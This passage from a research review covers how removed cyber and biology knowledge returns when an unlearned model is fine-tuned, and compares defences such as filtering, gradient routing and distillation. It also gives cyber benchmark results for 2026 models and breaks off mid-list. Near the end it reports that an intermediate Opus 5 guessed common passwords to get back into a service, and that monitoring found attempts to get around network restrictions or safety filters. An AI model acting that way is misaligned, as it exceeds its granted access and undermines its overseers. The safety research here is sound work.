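The bottom three methods in the table allowed the least recovery, but they also reduced general-knowledge scores to about the level of guessing. A model that can't answer questions on any subject can't answer hacking questions either, even if it retains the knowledge, and a few dozen documents aren't enough to repair it, so their low recovery isn't good evidence that they are better defences. On ordinary encyclopedia text, the gradient-ascent model's perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts the next token, was about a thousand times the original model's.

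The damaged model may still hold the knowledge. Gradient ascent did similar damage to Ataee and Triantafillou's Zephyr-7B, yet the same fine-tuning brought back an average of 16.5 points across biology and cyber. Gradient difference also looks less like erasure on models that can recover. In *Limits of Convergence-Rate Control for Open-Weight Safety*, Rosati, Zeng and colleagues (2026) started from a gradient-difference model that scored 22.7% on WMDP's biology questions. Further training raised the score to between 57% and 62% in four of their five set-ups. They did not hold facts out of the training, so some of this gain could be new learning.

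Damage also misleads people who try to predict durability without fine-tuning the model. One proposal is to measure how far unlearning moved the weights, on the theory that skills are harder to restore in a model far from the original. Chen and colleagues found that models they had ruined with random noise scored highest on this measure. Their alternative checks whether the change falls on weights that matter more for the forgotten text than for the retained text. It predicted recovery better, even after they left out models built with their own unlearning method.

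A small gain from relearning can also mean that unlearning had no effect. Ataee and Triantafillou's largest model, Qwen3-32B, scored 60.1% on WMDP-cyber originally and 60.8% after RMU, so relearning had nothing to restore and barely changed the score. Telling these cases apart requires scores from before unlearning, after unlearning and after relearning, along with a test of general ability.

### Whether unrelated text is enough

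An early report found that ten unrelated examples could undo RMU, but later results are mixed. Dang and colleagues fine-tuned their unlearned models on 5 to 1,000 Wikipedia passages, and the lost knowledge did not return. By contrast, Chen and colleagues fine-tuned an RMU version of the larger Qwen2.5-14B only on retain data, with no text from the forget set, and its WMDP-cyber score rose from 47.9% to 55.2%. The score before unlearning was 58.3%, so the recovery fraction is 0.70.

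Part of the disagreement is probably about what counts as unrelated data. WMDP's retain and forget sets for hacking both come from the code-sharing site GitHub and differ in the keywords used to collect them. If Chen and colleagues used that retain set, their benign data was much closer to hacking than encyclopedia text is. Dang and colleagues class text like that in the retain set as related, and found that small amounts of it fully restored the lost knowledge.

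Chen and colleagues also describe a mechanism that would make it important how close the fine-tuning text is to the removed topic. In a simple layer, each adjustment to a weight is proportional to the activity of its input, so the weight doesn't change if the training text never activates that input. Wikipedia articles would mostly leave inactive the topic-specific neurons that Shone and Dunlap found in the best-scoring methods, while a page about configuring a server might activate some of them. Ordinary text might undo gradient ascent and NPO more easily, because the neurons they amplify are active on all kinds of text. This would be worth testing directly.

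The unlearned models also differed. RMU replaces the activation on forget text with a fixed target, while the main method of Dang and colleagues adds a fixed vector to the original activation, which leaves more of it in place. The length and strength of the fine-tuning can also determine the result, as the tests of defences below show. These differences don't fully explain why ten unrelated examples were enough for Łucki and colleagues, particularly since Dang and colleagues took most of their recovery tests from the Łucki paper.

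For accidental recovery, fine-tuning on related but harmless text matters more than fine-tuning on Wikipedia, because the repair records a company might use to fine-tune its agent are much more like the GitHub pages than encyclopedia articles.

### Defences against relearning

Developers have tried to build models that don't regain removed skills when fine-tuned. TAR, one of the best-known attempts, simulates attacks during training. According to Deeb and Roger, its creators had already found that it fails against parameter-efficient fine-tuning, a popular, low-compute method that trains only a small set of added weights. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) then showed that small changes in how researchers run a test can make the same safeguard look durable or make it fail.

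Rosati and colleagues' results show that testing with only one fine-tuning set-up can make a protection look much stronger than it is. They fine-tuned protected versions of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct in five set-ups and tested them on WMDP's biology questions. In the gentlest set-up, the TAR model went from 29.0% to 30.7% after 510 steps, while an RMU model reached 55.8%. In the other four set-ups, the TAR model reached 61% to 64% within about 66 to 126 steps. The RMU model needed 23 to 40 steps, so TAR made relearning two to three times slower.

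Rosati and colleagues think that many defences of this kind work by slowing training down, and they derive a limit on what that can achieve. For a standard form of training, the number of steps $k$ that guarantees a nearly flat point, where training has little left to improve, is

$$k\ge\frac{L^2\,\lVert\theta_0-\theta_*\rVert^2}{\varepsilon^2}$$

Here $\theta_0$ is the starting set of weights, $\theta_*$ is the flat point, and $\varepsilon$ is how flat the point has to be. $L$ describes how sharply the slope of the loss can change as the weights move. The distance between $\theta_0$ and $\theta_*$ is usually short in fine-tuning, so the defender's best option is to raise $L$. Doubling $L$ quadruples the number of steps. Rosati and colleagues built a method that raises $L$ while barely changing the model's outputs, then proved that an attacker who knows enough about such methods can restore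 the normal speed by enlarging the model. The work this takes grows only in proportion to the model's size.

That makes it harder to keep the skills from determined attackers. But Rosati and colleagues treat accidental misuse separately, and slowing the skills' return may still help there. A company that does only a little fine-tuning might stop before the model regains much.

Several defences from 2026 slow relearning. *Model Immunization Beyond Condition Numbers* (2026) tests one called BECON on biology, using a score that is higher when forgetting is more thorough. After three passes through the relearning data, the score for NPO alone fell from 0.74 to 0.49, while the score for NPO with BECON stayed at 0.74. With sixty relearning examples, the score fell to 0.37 for NPO alone and 0.64 with BECON. Such protection can end abruptly. In *Unlearning Deceptive Behaviors in LLMs with Contrastive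 Forget Sets* (2026), which concerns deception and not hacking, a hardened model behaved deceptively in about 2% to 3% of tests after ten relearning examples and in 88% after twenty-five.

Chen and colleagues tried pruning, which sets chosen weights to zero. They picked weights that matter for the forget text and are less important for the retain text. On Qwen2.5-14B, this lowered the WMDP-cyber score from 58.3% to 42.9%, and the score did not recover after fine-tuning on retain data (41.7%). However, pruning had left much of the model's hacking knowledge in place, and its MMLU score had dropped from 78.8% to 66.8%. They also expect the protection to weaken if the attacker has text from the forget set, because such text reactivates the relevant parts of the model.

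Xiao and colleagues report the strongest result on hacking questions. They add a step that excludes the dominant directions from the unlearning objective, so the changes fall along directions that relearning restores slowly. They combined this step with CIR, Sondej and Yang's method, and with an objective that pushes the outputs of certain layers away from their original values. The WMDP-cyber score fell from 57.6% to 25.9% and rose only to 31.6% after retraining, a recovery fraction of 0.18. MMLU barely changed, at 64.7% against 65.1%. Without the new step, the recovery fraction was 0.45, so CIR and the layer objective contribute much of the benefit. Adding the step to plain RMU achieved very little, with a recovery fraction of 0.87.

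This looks like real progress, since the model stayed useful and the held-out design rules out the easiest objections. The exact size of the remaining recovery is less certain, because the 5.7-point gain is about as large as the uncertainty Deeb and Roger reported in their own similar tests, which was up to 5.5 points either way. Xiao and colleagues argue that longer training wouldn't reliably restore the weaker directions, because the signals along them tend to cancel out across examples, but their theory simplifies how training works. They also chose the main attack themselves. RepNoise, an earlier defence that adds noise to a model's internal representations of harmful text, had seemed resistant too, until Deeb and Roger searched more widely for training settings that would defeat it. They then recovered as much accuracy as they got by fine-tuning the original model.

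## Keeping the knowledge out during training

Xiao and colleagues made unlearning harder to reverse by concentrating its changes in parts of the model that relearning restores slowly. A developer can also try to keep the knowledge out of the weights from the start, or confine it to a small group of weights and delete them before release.

Keeping knowledge out during training should last longer than removing it afterward. Fine-tuning on a few hidden facts can bring back the rest, but a model that never learned the facts has to be taught each one it can't work out from what it already knows. The effort needed to add the missing knowledge should therefore grow with the amount missing.

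### Two models with the same outputs

A clean test needs two models that behave alike before anyone fine-tunes them, although only one of them ever learned the material. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, built such a pair. They trained a small model, with 100 million parameters (individual weights), on a billion tokens of English and a billion of Korean, and another on the English alone. They then trained the bilingual model to copy the English-only model's predictions on text in both languages, by shrinking a measure of disagreement called the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

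$$D(p\,\|\,q)=\sum_v p(v)\log\frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

Here $p(v)$ is the probability that the English-only model gives to $v$ as the next token, and $q(v)$ is the probability that the model copying it gives. If the English-only model splits its prediction evenly between two tokens and the copy gives them 90% and 10%, the divergence is about 0.51. The divergence is zero when the two models agree exactly, and it fell close to zero in the experiment.

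Lee and colleagues then fine-tuned both models on Korean for 500 steps. The bilingual model learned Korean much faster than the English-only model, even though their outputs had been almost the same before. They also trained a model with random starting weights to copy the English-only model, and it learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model did. They found the same pattern when the skill to remove was multiplication and division.

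This is strong evidence for the basic claim, at least in small models. It also means a developer can't confirm that knowledge has been removed by checking that the model behaves as if it lacks the knowledge, however thorough the check.

### Filtering biology out of the training data

The largest of these experiments concerns biology, not hacking. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, pre-trained several models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens each, with and without filtering. Their filter had two stages:

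1. A language model drew up a list of key terms from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. The filter flagged any training document that contained at least two of them.
2. A small classifier read the flagged documents and returned the harmless ones to the training data.

For their most heavily filtered model, they skipped the classifier and discarded the 8.42% of pre-training documents that the list had flagged. They found no loss of ability on unrelated subjects. Even with the classifier, filtering used less than 1% as much computing power as training.

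The researchers then attacked the models by fine-tuning them on WMDP's biology forget set for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens. The filtered models remained substantially resistant throughout, while earlier methods of protecting a finished model had consistently failed within several hundred steps. Fine-tuning on Wikipedia text did not raise the filtered models' biology scores, but it quickly undid circuit breaking, a method that trains a finished model to scramble its activations on harmful text.

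O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest answer scores 46% on WMDP's biology questions, well above guessing. They therefore dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and tested the models without showing them the options. One attack, adjusting the filtered models' activations directly, was surprisingly effective on the multiple-choice version but not when the options were hidden. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that it taught the models tricks for multiple-choice exams.

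Ten thousand training steps is a lot compared with the attacks in the previous section, but it took only about 17 hours on two graphics processors. O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run a hundred steps can run a few thousand more at little extra cost. They expect good training data to be harder to get than computing time, since WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000 to make. The filtered models could also still use biology from a passage included in their prompt.

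The shortage of data is probably a much weaker obstacle for hacking. *RedSage* (2026), a paper on a language model for security work, trained a classifier to pick cybersecurity text out of a public collection of web pages. The resulting collection has about 13 million documents and 11.7 billion tokens, nearly forty times the amount of biology text used in the attack on the filtered models. Much of it may be useless to an attacker, but it was already public, so nobody had to commission it from experts.

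Filtering also doesn't make new material harder for a model to learn. *Preemptive LLM Unlearning against Forbidden Capability Acquisition via Gradient Sealing* describes an attempt to make the released weights resist such learning. The method uses stand-in data because the developer cannot see or change what an attacker will train on.

### Setting weights aside for deletion

The model learns from any dangerous documents that a filter misses. Gradient routing, which Alex Cloud and others introduced in 2024, is meant to cope better with such mistakes. In ordinary training, a program calculates how a small change to each weight would affect the error on the current text, which is called the gradient, and adjusts the weights to reduce that error. Gradient routing blocks some of the adjustments, depending on the subject of the text, so that knowledge of that subject collects in a chosen part of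 the model.

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, developed a version called selective gradient masking. They reserved a few neurons and one attention head (a component that passes information between tokens) in each layer for the subject they wanted to remove. They treated the training text in three ways.

| Label on the text | Weights that make the prediction | Weights that training updates |
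|---|---|---|
| Subject to remove | All | Reserved weights only |
| Ordinary | All except the reserved weights | Ordinary weights only |
| None | All | All |

When training ends, the developer sets the reserved weights to zero. The rest of the model should keep working, because it was trained on ordinary text without them.

Once the reserved weights have begun to specialise in the forbidden subject, unlabelled text on that subject updates them much more strongly than other text does, even when nothing is blocked. This limits how much the ordinary weights learn from it. Shilov and colleagues call this absorption, and measured it by removing Spanish from a model trained on English and Spanish children's stories. In one test, they left a fifth of the Spanish unlabelled, about 144 million tokens. After deletion, the model predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000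 tokens of it, so less than 1% of the unlabelled material had leaked through. If they had instead filtered out the labelled Spanish, the model would have learned from all of the unlabelled text. The leakage fell as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

They then trained a 254-million-parameter model on English Wikipedia, removed its knowledge of biology, and measured how much fine-tuning it took to restore that knowledge to the level of a model trained on all the data.

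| Method | Fine-tuning steps | Biology tokens |
|---|---|---|
| RMU, applied after training | 50 | 13 million |
| Filtering out biology articles | 325 | 85 million |
| Filtering out biology, medicine, chemistry and environment | 350 | 92 million |
| Selective gradient masking | 350 | 92 million |

Biology made up 3.7% of the 3.7 billion tokens in the full training data, or about 137 million. The models in the bottom two rows therefore needed about two-thirds as much biology text as the full training data contained, while the RMU model needed less than a tenth. We would expect roughly this result if RMU had left the knowledge in place and the other methods had kept it out. Selective gradient masking slowed the learning of general knowledge by 5% to 6%.

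### Removable modules for four subjects

A developer may want several versions of a model, such as one with security knowledge for vetted defenders and one without it for everyone else. With filtering, each version needs its own training run. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, produced all the versions in one run with a method called GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules). They added small groups of neurons, or modules, to every layer, one for each sensitive subject. The output of a layer's neurons is then

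$$h_{\text{out}}=\sum_{i=1}^{N}m_i\,E_i(h_{\text{in}})$$

where $h_{\text{in}}$ is the activation that enters, $E_1$ is the large shared core, and $E_2$ to $E_N$ are the modules. Each $m_i$ is 1 if that part is switched on and 0 if it is off. The core is always on.

During training, the text decides which parts take part:

1. On text about a sensitive subject, the core and that subject's module make the prediction together. Training always updates the module, and updates the shared weights only some of the time.
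2. On general text, the core makes the prediction and training updates the shared weights. Occasionally a random module is switched on and updated too, so that the core works with or without it.
3. After training, the developer deletes a module by setting its $m_i$ to 0.

In the main experiment, Roland and colleagues trained models with 800 million parameters on 16 billion tokens of general web text, code and scientific papers. They added about 40 million tokens for each of four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp, which stood in for specialised code. Each subject has its own module, and the four modules can be switched on and off in 16 combinations. According to Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, the general weights are frozen while the model learns from sensitive text. In the 800-million-parameter model, they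 were frozen only about half the time, so some sensitive material reached them by design.

### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues report their results as compute ratios. For a model $M$ and a subject $D$, the ratio is

$$\mathrm{CR}(M,D)=\frac{L_D^{-1}(\ell(M,D))}{L_D^{-1}(\ell(M_0,D))}$$

Here $\ell$ is the error in predicting text on the subject, and $M_0$ is a baseline model trained on all the data. $L_D^{-1}$ gives the number of training steps the baseline took to reach a given error. If the baseline trained for 20,000 steps, and a model without its security module predicts security papers as well as the baseline did at step 12,000, that model's compute ratio is 12,000/20,000, or 0.6.

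A model with a ratio of 0.6 is far from ignorant. Prediction error falls quickly early in training and then very slowly, so the last 40% of a training run may reduce it only slightly. If the error were proportional to the number of steps raised to the power −0.1, a ratio of 0.6 would mean an error only about 5% higher than the baseline's.

The most complete figures come from experiments with a 26-million-parameter model and children's stories on 48 topics, four of which had modules. Roland and colleagues compared GRAM with filtering, with MaxEnt (an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions as uncertain as possible on text it should forget), and with LoRA, a parameter-efficient fine-tuning method. For LoRA, they trained a model on general data, froze it, and taught each sensitive topic to a separate set of added weights that the developer can leave out.

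| Method | Ratio on general stories | Ratio on removed topics | Ratio on removed topics after fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

MaxEnt lost nearly all its effect after fine-tuning. The other methods kept more of theirs, though for LoRA this was partly because its effect was smaller to begin with. LoRA also had worse general performance. Even the filtered models predicted text on unseen topics fairly well, presumably because a story about aliens uses mostly the same words as any other story.

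The 800-million-parameter models behaved similarly. Filtering, GRAM and LoRA gave close results and resisted fine-tuning about equally, while fine-tuning mostly reversed MaxEnt. However, the fine-tuning attack was small, using about half a million tokens per subject, or 1.3% of what the baseline was trained on. Roland and colleagues expect that a larger attack would partly restore the knowledge even in filtered models.

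### Cybersecurity by itself

Most of the reported results average over several subjects, but two tests measure cybersecurity separately. In one, Roland and colleagues multiplied the security module's output by increasing numbers between 0 and 1. The model's prediction of security papers improved steadily until it was about as good as the baseline's, while its prediction of general text stayed the same. The module therefore seems to hold most of what the model learned from those papers beyond its general knowledge.

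In the other test, the researchers deleted the module and looked at which words in a sentence became harder to predict. The sentence defines the success rate of attacks that fool a machine-learning model into misclassifying its inputs, a topic unrelated to breaking into computers. Prediction error rose on specialised terms, including "attack" and "misclassify", and hardly at all on ordinary words.

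The 40 million cybersecurity tokens came from academic papers on security, cryptography, networks and operating systems, while the shared weights were trained on 2.4 billion tokens of ordinary code and 13.4 billion tokens of educational web pages. Deleting the module would therefore remove some research vocabulary, but probably little of what an agent needs to repair the broken service or use the stray password.

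### Whether removal improves with size

Roland and colleagues repeated the comparison at seven sizes, from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the training data with model size. They kept virology and removed cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp. With filtering, GRAM or LoRA, larger models fell further behind the baseline on the removed subjects, while their general performance stayed close to it. Their explanation is that a small model learns mostly general features of language, which it can pick up from any text, while a larger model also learns details specific to a subject, which it can't get from text about other subjects.

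Rathi and Radford found a similar trend when they filtered medical text out of the training data of models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters. At the largest size, the model trained with their best filter predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computing power. The filtered model scored about the same as guessing on multiple-choice medical exams.

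The trend is encouraging, but it is relative to a baseline that also improves with size. Roland and colleagues point out that the larger models are still better at the removed subjects in absolute terms. If the harm depends on reaching a fixed level of skill, such as being able to use a password found in a script, falling further behind the baseline may not prevent it.

The larger models also resisted fine-tuning better, but this is partly due to the test's design. The attack used half a million tokens at every model size, while the training data grew with the model. The attack text therefore equaled about a fifth of the original data on each subject for the smallest model and about 0.2% for the largest. A determined attacker would presumably use more text on a larger model. Roland and colleagues also trained each of the two largest sizes only once, so the results for those sizes are less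 certain.

### Copying an unlearned model into fresh weights

A developer who has already trained a model on unfiltered data would have to pay for a new training run to filter that data. Lee and colleagues offer a way to reuse the finished model through distillation, in which a "student" model learns to reproduce the predictions of a "teacher". Companies already use distillation to make smaller, cheaper models.

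One method applies ordinary unlearning to a teacher model, then distills it into a student with random starting weights, which learns only from the teacher's predictions. The students relearned Korean or multiplication much more slowly than the unlearned teachers did, and in some cases nearly as slowly as a model trained on perfectly filtered data. The method works less well if the unlearning was poor. In the arithmetic test, distillation helped less after unlearning with RMU than with MaxEnt. RMU had left the teacher able to answer 6.8% of the forbidden questions, against 1.3% for MaxEnt, and had done more damage to addition and subtraction.

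The unlearned teacher is in effect a filter, since its predictions become uninformative when the text is about the forbidden subject. The practical advantage is that Lee and colleagues needed labels for only about 0.01% of the pre-training data, whereas a developer who filters has to classify all of it.

Training a student from random weights is expensive, so they also tried damaging the unlearned model and repairing it by distillation. The damaged weights are

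$$\theta_{\text{damaged}}=(1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}}+\alpha\beta N$$

where $N$ is random noise, $\beta$ sets the strength of the noise, and $\alpha$ sets how much of the old model to discard. More damage gives a more durable removal but takes longer to repair. At the strongest setting, the result was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and used 60% to 80% of the computing power. That is cheaper than starting again, but it is still enormously more than ordinary unlearning costs.

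Lee and colleagues also tried this on WMDP-cyber with Gemma-2-2B, a small open-weight model from Google. They set $\alpha$ to 0.25 and $\beta$ to 0, which shrinks every weight by a quarter. The repaired models resisted relearning better than models that had only undergone MaxEnt or RMU. But they scored 4.88% lower on MMLU on average, and other methods offered a similar balance between durability and general ability. Lee and colleagues attribute these shortcomings to too little repair, since they distilled on text equal to only 0.015% of the original training data. A company could use much more, so this test probably understates how well the method works. Even so, the evidence for the method is weaker for hacking knowledge than for Korean.

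### Security material in ordinary code

O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on biology because the knowledge is precise and comes from a small subset of the training documents. Access skills are probably less confined to a small subset than they are precise. A forum answer about why a service won't start may explain file ownership, how to change it, and when to use an administrator's account. Manuals and installation scripts contain the same information, and an agent needs it to repair the service.

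Models also learn about security from the flaws in ordinary code. According to *From Code Foundation Models to Agents and Applications* (2025), insecure patterns are common in the public repositories that companies use to train programming models. A model trained on thousands of programs that mishandle passwords, and on the later fixes, has learned something about finding such flaws even if no document mentions an attack.

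A filter for access skills that removes only documents openly about hacking would therefore leave most of the know-how in. Also removing everything that explains permissions, credentials and network services would probably make the model a worse programmer and administrator. Filtering on words like "password" and "permission" would flag a great deal of harmless text. Biology is easier to filter, since a word like "pathogen" is a reasonable clue to the subject, but even there the filters make many mistakes. Shilov and colleagues cite a biology classifier by O'Brien and colleagues that caught 98% of the target documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were targets.

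None of these experiments measured the effect on coding ability, but Shilov and colleagues' results suggest it could be harmful. When they filtered out medicine, chemistry and environment articles along with biology, the model got noticeably worse at those neighbouring subjects.

Rathi and Radford's approach looks better suited to mixed documents, because it filters individual tokens. The whole page can stay in the model's input, but training skips the tokens a classifier has marked, so the model doesn't learn to predict them. In some runs they also hid those tokens from the model. In the largest model, token filtering had the 7,000-fold effect mentioned above, compared with about 30-fold for removing whole documents. Token filtering also did less damage to the model's knowledge of biology, which they wanted to keep.

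This could preserve the useful parts of a forum answer that ends with a working exploit. It would help less with the permissions advice, because the command that repairs the service can have exactly the same tokens as one that oversteps, and the text often doesn't show which one it is.

Gradient routing may have an advantage here, since it tolerates missing labels. In a test with 400-million-parameter models, Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half the training data. The ratio on removed subjects was 0.85 with filtering and with LoRA, but 0.60 with GRAM. However, they hid labels regardless of what the text was about, while a real classifier would make its mistakes mainly on the documents that look most like ordinary administration. GRAM's core would learn most easily from those documents. Roland and colleagues list such errors as an open question. Anthropic adds that some sensitive abilities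 may be so entangled with general knowledge that no method can separate them cleanly.

The tests in these studies also covered much less than an agent does. Roland and colleagues, like Shilov and colleagues, measured how well a model predicts text, while O'Brien and colleagues relied mostly on exam questions. None of the models had more than 7 billion parameters, far fewer than the leading systems have. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any of its products. Roland and colleagues also do not know whether the separation survives the training that follows pre-training. This gap is serious for access skills, because a model that never read about break-ins could still learn to get past errors during reinforcement learning on thousands of broken machines.

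## Released models whose makers left out cyber training

In 2026, a few companies released models far stronger than those in the filtering and routing experiments, after leaving out some of the training that would have made them better at hacking. These releases were not controlled studies, but the developers published results on hands-on tasks, in which an agent acts on a real or simulated system instead of answering questions about it.

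### Anthropic's Opus and Sonnet models

Anthropic's strongest models for hacking are its Mythos models. The company offered an early one, Mythos Preview, only to selected organisations for defensive work (Ding and Anderson). Anyone can use its Opus and Sonnet models. While training Claude Opus 4.7, released in April 2026, Anthropic tried to selectively reduce the model's cyber skills, meaning skills at both attacking and defending computer systems. Opus 4.8 followed at the end of May, and Anthropic (2026) judged that it did not advance beyond Mythos Preview.

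Anthropic says it left cyber training out of its next two models. The June *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5, which covers the model's abilities and risks, attributes any cyber skill to general capabilities rather than targeted training. The July *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 gives much the same explanation, as Anthropic did not deliberately train that model on cybersecurity tasks.

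The word "deliberately" allows for incidental learning, and Opus 5 presumably still picked up some security knowledge from ordinary code and repair work. It is unclear whether Anthropic continued the policy with Opus 5.5, the next model.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

An attacker who finds a flaw in a program still has to turn it into control of the machine. Lee and Brumley (2026), in *ExploitBench*, compare this to climbing a ladder, from running the faulty line of code or crashing the program near the bottom to full control of the target at the top. The hard part is in between, where the attacker has to turn a fault that only breaks the program into a reliable way to control it. The benchmark marks 16 steps on this ladder for each of 41 flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript.

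Anthropic tested Opus 5 on ExploitBench and several other benchmarks with the product's safeguards switched off, so the results reflect what the model can do without filtering. One in-house test uses about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects from OSS-Fuzz, Google's automated bug-finding programme. The model isn't told where the flaws are. It scores 0.2 for causing a crash that involves a memory error, and up to 1.0 for taking control of what the program does next.

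Another test starts at a more advanced stage. The model receives crashes that an earlier Claude model had found in Firefox 147, and it must pick one and build an exploit that copies a secret.

| Test and measure | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OSS-Fuzz: targets where the model found a flaw | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: full exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox: trials with at least partial control | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
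| Firefox: trials with a full exploit | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| ExploitBench: average points reached, out of 16 | 5.56 | 10.14 | 10.80 |
| ExploitBench: full exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |

On OSS-Fuzz, Opus 5 found flaws about as often as Mythos 5 but built only 4 full exploits, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. With numbers this small, two equally good models would still produce a split at least that lopsided about one time in twenty. The Firefox results are more convincing. Opus 5 got at least partial control in 218 of 250 trials and turned 60% of those into full exploits. Mythos 5 got at least partial control in 225 trials and turned 98% of those into full exploits.

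Anthropic reads both tests as showing that Opus 5 is nearly as good as Mythos 5 at finding flaws. The Firefox test can't really show this, because the model starts from crashes that another model found. The evidence about finding flaws comes mostly from OSS-Fuzz.

The ExploitBench results also give a rough idea of how much general ability contributes. Opus 5 produced 99 full exploits, while Opus 4.8, released less than two months earlier, produced 2, and Sonnet 5 produced none. According to Anthropic, neither Sonnet 5 nor Opus 5 received targeted cyber training, so the 99-exploit gap between them probably comes mainly from a difference in overall capability. That gap is three times as large as the 33-exploit gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5.

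### Attacks on whole networks

The gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 largely disappeared in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that evaluates advanced models. The institute ran early versions of Opus 5 on three cyber ranges, which are simulated networks that an agent attacks from start to finish. Opus 5 performed about as well as Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview, according to the institute's findings, which Anthropic reproduces in the system card.

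One range, called The Last Ones, simulates a company network. Opus 5 completed the attack in eight of ten attempts. Doing Life is a similar network with some basic defences, such as antivirus software on every machine. No model has completed it. Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one further than any earlier model, but on average it completed fewer steps than the two Mythos models. Opus 5 also failed to complete Cooling Tower, a simulated industrial control system. Only Mythos Preview has completed that range, in three of ten attempts.

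The institute builds its ranges around weaknesses that are common in real organisations, including outdated software, configuration errors and reused credentials. These resemble the stray password on the test machine much more than a browser memory fault does. An agent that gets in with a password it has found doesn't need to develop an exploit, so a lack of practice at exploit development wouldn't hinder it much. Attacking the ranges is often easier than attacking a real network, because the agent starts with a foothold and an objective, and nobody responds to alarms. The institute concluded that Opus 5 could attack small company networks with weak security once it was inside.

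CyScenarioBench, a benchmark by the company Irregular, also tests attacks in several stages, but its networks include simulated employees and defensive monitoring that responds. Mythos 5 did better here, solving 47.0% of the nine challenges Anthropic used, compared with 33.7% for Opus 5. It seems to have some advantage at longer operations, perhaps because it recovers better when something goes wrong. Opus 5 still did better than Opus 4.8, which solved 24.4%, and far better than Sonnet 5, which solved 3.3%.

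An intermediate version of Opus 5 also tried to guess common passwords outside any hacking test, during internal use at Anthropic. It had been accidentally logged out of a service and was trying to get back in to finish the user's task. Anthropic's monitoring found attempts to get around network restrictions or safety filters, and more rarely attempts to access a service illegitimately, in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. Guessing a common password takes almost no specialist knowledge, so it is hard to see how leaving out cyber training would prevent it.

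Although Anthropic left cyber training out of Opus 5, the model's cyber skills sometimes approach those of Mythos 5, so the company gave it nearly the same safeguards as Claude Fable 5, its most capable generally available model at the time. A small classifier uses the model's activations to flag suspicious traffic, and a second model then helps decide whether to block the conversation.

### What the gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5 can show

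Anthropic presents Opus 5's weakness at exploiting flaws as a deliberate result of avoiding offensive training, according to SecurityWeek. In *Claude Opus 5*, the blogger thezvi attributes the weakness only partly to the avoided training. That seems about right, because Opus 5 differs from Fable 5 in more than cyber training. It was built to be cheaper, at half the price of Fable 5, and a cheaper model could be worse at long, difficult tasks for many reasons.

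Opus 5 and Mythos 5 are close in several areas other than exploitation. Anthropic rates them as comparable at AI research and development, and Opus 5 beats Mythos 5 on some general tests. If Opus 5 were weaker overall, we would expect it to fall behind more evenly, so the omission of cyber training is a plausible cause of the exploitation gap. The size of its effect is unknown. To measure it, Anthropic would have to train a second version of Opus 5 with cyber tasks included.

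The gap also depends on which Mythos model is compared. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 substantially outperformed Opus 5 on almost all the cyber tests it published, including ExploitBench, OSS-Fuzz and Firefox.

### Why finding survived better than exploiting

Part of the explanation may be arithmetic. Finding a flaw can count as a success after a single crash, while a full exploit needs a series of steps to work. If there are $n$ steps and the model gets each one right with probability $p$, independently of the others, then

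$$P(\text{full exploit})=p^{\,n}$$

Two models that succeed at 95% and 90% of steps look almost equally good on a single step, but over ten steps they succeed about 60% and 35% of the time. A slightly weaker model would look nearly as good at finding flaws and much worse at exploiting them, regardless of what its developer left out of training. The ExploitBench results fit this reasonably well, since Opus 5 reached only 6% fewer points than Mythos 5 but built 25% fewer full exploits.

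A small, uniform difference in ability explains the Firefox results less well. If getting from partial control to a full exploit takes five more steps, Opus 5 would have to fail each one about 10% of the time to match the results, and Mythos 5 only about 0.4%. Yet the two models were almost equally good at getting partial control, so Opus 5 seems to have a particular weakness in the later steps.

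Those later steps are also where cyber training would probably help most. Finding a flaw is close to ordinary debugging and code review, which developers want their models to be good at, so a model can get plenty of practice at it from general coding tasks. Anthropic describes finding bugs in source code as a core part of writing secure software, and lets all users use Opus 5 for it. Very few programming jobs involve turning a memory fault into control of a browser protected by several defences, so general coding tasks give a model hardly any practice at that.

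The tests of finding vulnerabilities may also have reached a ceiling. The two models that scored 79.4% and 80% on OSS-Fuzz may both have found nearly everything they reasonably could, in which case the benchmark would not show whether Mythos 5 is better at finding vulnerabilities. Anthropic had already dropped another benchmark, CyberGym, because the best models scored at or near the maximum.

If overlap with ordinary work is the main reason, leaving out cyber training should have the least effect on the access skills that system administrators use every day. The near tie on the UK ranges is consistent with this, though three ranges aren't much evidence.

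### Moonshot's two versions of one model

The Chinese company Moonshot AI ran something closer to a controlled test before releasing Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The model is the open-weight successor to Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Moonshot's launch post describes it as a version of K3 with substantially more post-training, including reinforcement learning across hundreds of subject areas.

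Maier (2026), in *Kimi K3.1 Pro*, summarises what Moonshot found about hacking. As post-training increased, the model became steadily better at finding and exploiting flaws, although nobody had set out to teach it to hack. Moonshot traced the improvement to two sources:

1. Security-related material in the general data for mid-training, a stage in which developers continue training a pre-trained model on more carefully chosen text.
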